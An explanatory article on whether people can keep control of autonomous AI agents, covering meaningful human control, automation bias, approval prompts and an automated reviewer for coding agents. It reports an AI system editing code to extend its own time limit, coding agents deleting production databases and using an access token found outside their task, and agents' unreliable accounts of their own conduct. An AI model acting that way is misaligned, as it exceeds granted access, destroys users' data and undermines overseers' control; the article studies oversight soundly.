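# Can humans keep control of AI systems that act on their own in specific domains?

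## What it means for a human to control an autonomous system

Human control is the principle in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics and regulation that people should decide what AI systems do on their behalf and be able to correct or stop them. The principle matters most for autonomous systems, which work on a task for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include software that writes and runs code, self-driving cars, trading programs and some weapons. Lawmakers, companies and researchers all endorse the principle, often in the phrase "keep humans at the wheel", but they mean quite different things by it.

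The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from advanced technology, promotes the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Under one of them, human control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should set the objectives. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about this principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene replied that it was not clear what violating it would mean, because people make AI systems and so have in some sense delegated whatever those systems decide. He gave the example of a walking robot whose controller is content to let it choose where each foot lands, as long as it obeys higher-level commands. On this reading, the principle requires only that people delegate knowingly.

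Organisations can fail to meet even that modest demand. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved AI agents operating in their systems, and only a fifth had any procedure for shutting old agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough, but they indicate a clear breach of Greene's version of the rule.

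Greene's deeper worry was about machines that behave flexibly: "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't kill anyone or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. *Who Can Say No?* compares delegating to an AI agent with granting a power of attorney, which hands over control in writing, to a named person, within limits, and in a form the giver can take back. Its claim that control handed to AI agents today has none of these features is too sweeping, since many agents let their users set permissions. Still, the comparison draws attention to the limits of delegation and the means of reversing it, rather than to the decision to delegate, which nearly always exists.

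### What there is to control

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an AI agent as a large language model (a program that interprets and produces text) joined to a layer of software that can act. The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan using files, websites and other programs. The agent chooses the procedure, so the user hands over discretion as well as labour. Passi and Singh call the space between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Mistakes can enter when the model makes the plan or when the action layer carries it out.

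How much an agent can do is separate from how long it runs unattended. An agent that can only use a calculator may do sums all day without supervision, while one with access to the whole web may check with its user constantly. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, most agents in use are not fully autonomous.

A person who "controls" such a system may control any of several things:

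- the goal it pursues
- the plan, if the person can read and change it before work starts
- each action, if the system must ask first
- the limits, such as which files it may open or how much it may spend
- the stopping of its activity
- the undoing of what it has already done

Operators often have some of these and lack others. An operator who uses a kill switch, which stops the system's activity at once, can prevent the next email but can't undo the hundred already sent. Limits can also be weaker than they look. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, it capped how long an experiment could run. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. A hard limit is a boundary set in advance that the operator cannot click past, and the system must also be unable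 to change it.

### In the loop, on the loop, and five roles for the user

Discussions of human control mostly use two terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing, since the system then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop.

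Older scales of automation blur the line between needing a human's approval and giving the human a chance to veto. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. On a later version, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind rather than degree, because a human who doesn't respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

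They also count people as on the loop if they review logs afterwards and adjust the system's future behaviour, or set its boundaries beforehand. One car can combine several arrangements, so whether a human is in the loop depends on the function. Suppose a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver has no control over emergency braking in the moment, though someone may have adjusted its sensitivity in advance.

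In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user. For each role, they imagine the same agent, with the same abilities, being asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Offers search terms, summaries and code while the user does the research | Run the whole task; the agent acts only on request or approval |
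| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share alongside the user | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, asking for the user's views on the way | Comment, request changes, pause; possibly no direct way to take over |
| Approver | Works alone, stopping for a password, a dead end or a consequential step | Choose in advance which actions need approval; then say yes or no |
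| Observer | Delivers a finished report, working around every obstacle | Read the activity log; switch the agent off |

The example illustrates that autonomy is a design choice. Designers can make a very capable agent wait for permission, or let a limited one run unsupervised on a simple job. Others already use the scheme, including the TrustX framework, which applies stricter governance to the higher levels.

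A user who moves from collaborator to consultant may lose the important ability to take control from the system while a task is under way. An approver is involved when the agent needs a password, but has no say over which sources the agent trusts unless someone listed that decision beforehand as needing approval. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever appears, and they leave open how to prevent this. A user's role determines what the user may do, but not how well the user can do it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability.

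### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" arose from dissatisfaction with merely having a human present. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most parties to the debate approve of the idea but have not yet agreed on a definition.

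*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on the philosophy of responsibility. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobe who sees every reason to run into the street and help, but cannot, fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper then treats the machine as part of the process by which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

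The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A good record alone cannot establish this kind of control. For example, a program can sort photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, if most of the wolf pictures it learned from had snow in the background. It would then label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between operator and machine, but *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises whether the machine's behaviour changes along with its controllers' reasons and goals.

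The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but feel no responsibility for its use, which they regard as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. The weapon fails the tracing condition because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

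In their example of a system that meets both conditions, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage, in an unlawful attack. The weapon does what she wants, in line with her reasons, and she knows what it will do and is plainly culpable, so she has meaningful human control even though she is committing a crime. The example also shows a weakness in the account, since tracking refers to the "relevant" reasons and people can disagree about whose reasons those are. In a more benign case, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists is arguably still under control if the road layout keeps cyclists away from it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions, so a system can run alone for long stretches and still satisfy both.

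An organisation can fake tracing by doing no more than naming a responsible person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and coined the title term for cases where responsibility falls on a human who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technological system stays intact, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the result an illusion of control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

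A human in the loop may still not be properly accountable for a decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a personnel executive, Herbert, who must sign off on rejections and rejects a job applicant on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert has good grounds to trust it because it is accredited, and he cannot discover the bias because it gives no reasons. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system made it, and on Kozlovski's analysis he is not properly accountable for the discrimination.

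Kozlovski's own objection is that the account assumes the relevant reasons, once a system has found and weighed them, point to one action, when often they don't. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, where neither is better and it would be silly to call them exactly equal. Designers can narrow the range of reasons a system considers, for example by having a car ignore whether its passenger's destination is a wise one, but ties of this sort will still occur within the narrower range. Something else must then determine the choice, and tracking does not specify what. According to Kozlovski, this is a problem for tracing too. The person who answers for the outcome cannot point to reasons that decided it. The objection looks serious for hiring or medical treatment, where good options differ in kind, but less so for a car that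 must stop for a pedestrian.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to agents whose actions are each defensible on their own. They imagine a professor whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot already taken, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice and whose supervision matters a great deal to her. If she had approved every refusal herself, she would have gained nothing from the secretary, and she might well have approved them all. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to state her longer-term commitments in advance. They propose a written agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, its boundaries, the values it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. She then reviews what happened and revises the agenda.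 The proposal is philosophical and untested, and Baum and colleagues accept that without technical means of making an agent follow the agenda, it is only a statement of intent.

### Four questions to put to any arrangement

Tracking and tracing tell us what control is for. They are hard to check on a Tuesday afternoon in a control room. Passi and Singh, who base their primer partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, list four conditions for effective oversight that translate more readily into questions:

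1. Knowledge: does the person understand what the system can do, where it fails and what it is meant for?
2. Observation: can the person see and interpret what it is doing, including the intermediate steps?
3. Control: can the person direct it, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions?
4. Timely intervention: can the person pause, redirect, reverse or shut it down before an error spreads?

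Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh find that builders mostly supply the means of intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, in part because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. In 2025, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control", citing permission requests and the ability to interrupt.

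Observing an autonomous system is hard even with complete records. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages about this trivia question, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to check how they reached the answer.

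### Bainbridge's ironies

Better displays and shorter logs would help with that, but they would not remove a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in industrial process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983). Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes handling emergencies.

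An operator who mostly monitors an automated system is badly prepared to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target, and months of watching a screen can make an experienced operator perform like a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retain what they use and learn from seeing the results. The operator also needs a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators in manually run plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually comes when something has gone wrong and more skill than normal is needed.

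Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Managers may make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is used because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

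She recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap. This is an early form of what engineers now call a safe fallback, the action a system takes when no person responds in time. Where failures unfold within seconds, she argued, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if nobody can achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For the cases in between, she recommended that operators regularly control the plant by hand or practice on simulators. The final irony she described was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training the human.

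Bainbridge was writing about operators at control panels, and the half-hour figure applies to watching a nearly unchanging display. It does not carry over directly to an official with a stack of files, or to a programmer answering an agent's questions every few minutes. The general argument has held up better. John Havens, then at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous situation is when people hear that a system works 99 per cent of the time and that they should just sit there.

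### Bias, complacency and the two rates

Researchers distinguish two ways people fail at supervising automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion despite having evidence that it is wrong, as when a clerk follows the software against the documents on the desk. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works, and so to miss the evidence of its errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Telling operators to be vigilant is therefore a weak remedy if they must also do other tasks.

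Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. Both come from signal detection, the study of how well an observer separates a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, while one who approves everything never raises a false alarm and, if 99 actions in 100 are harmless, is right 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious raises both rates. To catch more without raising more false alarms, the reviewer needs better information, more skill or more time. In ordinary work nobody knows which actions were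 harmful, so measuring the catch rate requires something like a seeded test, in which testers slip known errors into a reviewer's normal work.

Some invented figures show how the two rates bear on Bainbridge's irony. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The reviewer stops 8 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones, so about one stop in 13 is justified. If the developer then improves the agent so that only 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the same reviewer, with the same rates, stops 8 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, and about one stop in 126 is justified. Nearly every objection now looks like a waste of time to the reviewer's colleagues, and before long to the reviewer too, yet two harmful actions still get through.

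## Coding agents and the people who approve their actions

A coding agent is a program that takes a request such as "fix this bug", then reads files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's machine until it finishes the job. Software developers were the first to use AI agents in large numbers. Software engineering makes up nearly half of all agent actions on the public interface of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, who approves or rejects risky actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic has found that people in this position catch very few of the actions they should reject.

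### What an approval prompt shows

Developers call the action layer of a coding agent the harness. The model writes a request, such as a command to run, and the harness executes it and returns the result. A long session may repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Before executing a request, the harness checks it against rules that allow some requests and forbid others. If no rule covers the request, the harness shows the developer the command and waits. The developer can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and click "don't ask again".

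The approval prompt shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the command erased the user's home directory, because the tilde is also shorthand for that directory. Anyone approving the command would have seen something short and tidy. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a deletion can reach much further than it seems to.

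Forty per cent of the harms whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish were irreversible. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does indicate that wrongly approving a prompt can cause irreversible harm.

Rules reduce the number of prompts but make each approval cover more. A developer who is tired of approving Python commands can add the rule "Bash(python:*)", which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Although the rule names only one tool, it permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs. It also approves later commands that the developer will never see.

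Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules like the Python one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

### An automated check in the reviewer's place

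Anthropic's auto mode hands most of the approving to a second AI model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent can read and search files without review. It can also freely edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can inspect and reverse changes with version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of code. The second model reviews most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

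This check runs in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and clears most of the false alarms. The material includes what the user typed and what the agent is trying to do, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision. More than twenty default rules specify what to block, such as irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside, and changes that skip a required review.

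When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules like the Python one, which would otherwise let dangerous commands bypass the check.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though users can still choose another mode. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

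### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To compare the check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts along the way. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the check on the same commands.

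The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the check stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
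| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the tester or the check is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943. Adding the human to the check raises the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first misses, but the testers stopped only 5.2 per cent of the commands the check missed, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it stopped. The commands that were hard for the check to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

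The gain also depends on who makes the final decision. If the check had only flagged commands and left the decision to the testers, and they had paid no more attention than they did in the study, the two together would have stopped just 137 commands, fewer than the testers stopped by themselves. A flag should make people look harder, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

The testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed steady.

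Anthropic built the check, ran the study and published it in the product announcement, so an independent repeat would be useful. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Developers might read more carefully when their own database is at stake, or not read at all if they are in a hurry and have approved similar commands for months. The study measured how people click through prompts, not how well a careful person can review them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

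A more serious omission is that the published results give no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, and a catch rate means little without one. Anthropic had separately tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, people reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, so they can't be rejecting much more than 3 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures come from different actions and probably different versions of the check. Even so, they suggest that the check doesn't catch more than people do just by blocking actions more readily, since that would have raised its false-alarm rate too.

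The check did less well on mistakes agents had made in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

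Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and an AI model did the grading.

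### Approvals in ordinary use

The same users who reject 3 per cent of single actions reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. A developer may reject a safe plan because it is ugly or slow, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often people catch unsafe plans. But it does show that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan is written in ordinary language, matches the level at which the developer was already thinking about the task, and arrives before the work has begun.

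Experienced users let coding agents run with full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more, according to usage data that Anthropic released in February 2026. As The Decoder summarises the data, new users give full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupt in about 9 per cent of work steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

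That is a reasonable interpretation, but an interruption does not necessarily stop a harmful action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the experienced users stopped or missed. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

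Developers' own accounts suggest that care in reviewing an agent's code doesn't carry over to approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among less careful code reviewers the share was 67 per cent, but the difference is not statistically significant. This matters because an action can do harm that doesn't appear in the code. For example, a developer might check every line of a new feature without learning that the agent deleted a database table while building it.

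Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't only that heavy users hear more stories and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

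These findings are self-reported, and the sample came from LinkedIn and a paid survey site. They do fit the results of *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Fewer than half of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read the requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent.

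People in the same survey did sort requests by risk. About three-quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 56 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. These answers suggest that people care what happens but ration their attention, using cues such as the type of command. Those cues fail when a dangerous command looks routine.

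### Prompts that show consequences

If people miss dangers because the approval prompt doesn't show them, a better prompt should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using an example of a danger that an ordinary prompt would not reveal. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private.

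Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests of this general kind, six safe and six unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with twenty people assigned to each. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

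| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as a consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is less certain that the consequence statement helped beyond the log. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated that adding the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. False alarms also rose with each addition of information, and the best prompt took 33 seconds to answer, twice as long as the plainest. At that rate, a hundred prompts would take most of an hour, so prompts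 like this can be used only for the few commands that matter.

Even with the plainest prompt, participants in this experiment caught 45 per cent of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The gap is probably due to the test conditions rather than sharper reviewers. The participants had nothing to do but review, they made only twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish and saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is much closer to normal work.

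### Rules that users write themselves

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that involved email, a trip to the airport and its aftermath. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

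The rule-writers did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who approved everything individually and 54 per cent for the group with the automated reviewer. The reason is fairly clear from their rules. Of the 140 they wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision. When asked during the simulated day, these participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

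In the group with the automated reviewer, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and people then approved 46 per cent of them. A referral was not a clear warning, because the model also referred three of the eleven actions that the task required, and the prompt didn't recommend refusing. Even so, the result helps with the question of who should have the last word, because when a person can overrule a check, the two together can catch at most what the check catches alone.

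Yan's definition of overreach is debatable, however. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Approving an extra action is a way of authorising it, so some of these "failures" may have been people getting what they wanted. That is harder to argue for reading private messages, which 74 per cent of the rule-writers who saw the request approved, compared with 35 per cent of those who reviewed each action individually. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers separately after random assignment had ended, and the difference between the rule-writers and the automated-reviewer group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

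### Two deletions

Experiments use planted commands. Two incidents from 2026 show what the intervention points look like when the data are real.

In February, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). The move relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what exists, called the state file. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, a platform holding two and a half years of students' coursework, but Grigorev put them in the same setup to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month.

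Grigorev had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any infrastructure and began building everything again. He noticed a long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and cancelled the job. His intervention worked because the list showed him the effect of the command.

Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, which Grigorev did not notice. Terraform's record now described the live course platform. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev read this, thought it logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

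So the person at this intervention point had the skill, authority and time to stop the command, but he lacked one fact from a few steps earlier. The text "terraform destroy" is the same whichever state file is in place, just as report.csv looks the same whatever is inside it. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake had already come to light once that evening, without any loss of data.

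Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored the database 24 hours later. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. The agent may no longer run Terraform commands, and he now reads each plan and executes it himself.

In the second incident, it is hard to find a moment when a person could have stepped in. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running a Claude model, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and went looking for another. The founder, Jer Crane, says in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF that the agent found an access token in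 a file unrelated to the task. The company had created this token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also gave permission to delete data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in the live system.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were deleted too, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. A human on the loop would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it within nine seconds. A human in the loop, asked to approve deleting a volume identified by a string of letters and digits, would have had to know which volume that was.

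The useful controls were at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, which gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, though Abdelwahab concedes that its design made tokens with full access the easiest to create. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

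Crane's title refers to a text in which the agent, asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. Those rules were instructions, and nothing enforced them. The list is also poor evidence of what went wrong, since agents' explanations of their own conduct are often incomplete or false. Passi and Singh argue for this reason that such explanations can't replace a proper record.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

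The low catch rates have led Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) to argue more pessimistically, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the work. They argue that long approval sessions exhaust people's attention, and that handing the work to an agent erodes their judgement and knowledge. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to software, with an added feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If the approvals come from tired people, training will favour the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, and oversight will get worse again.

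They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more merely because it offers one.

Tiredness could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The testers may have seen fifty harmless prompts and reasonably expected another. Or those who got through fifty prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. A break would help only with tiredness, and the published results don't show which explanations apply.

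Other findings count against the stronger claim that approving things destroys people's judgement. Experienced users interrupt more often than beginners do, but if the claim were true, they should object less across the board. Users who click through commands still reject more than a third of plans. In Yan's experiment, the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action (11 on average against 18) and still approved more of the overreaching actions, so the number of prompts can't fully explain why people approve them.

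None of these studies measured lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and on developers' own reports of losing touch with their code. To test the claim on coding agents, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and check at intervals whether they could still find planted errors unaided.

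The data support only the narrower conclusion that people stop paying attention to single commands when they see a great many, hardly any are dangerous, and the text doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones. Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fit this diagnosis. They would have the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, ask for explicit confirmation only for consequential steps, and let software check whatever needs no judgement. They also recommend that the person who approves an action should not be the one who benefits from it. That is hard to arrange for a developer working alone, who both supervises the agent and wants the job finished.

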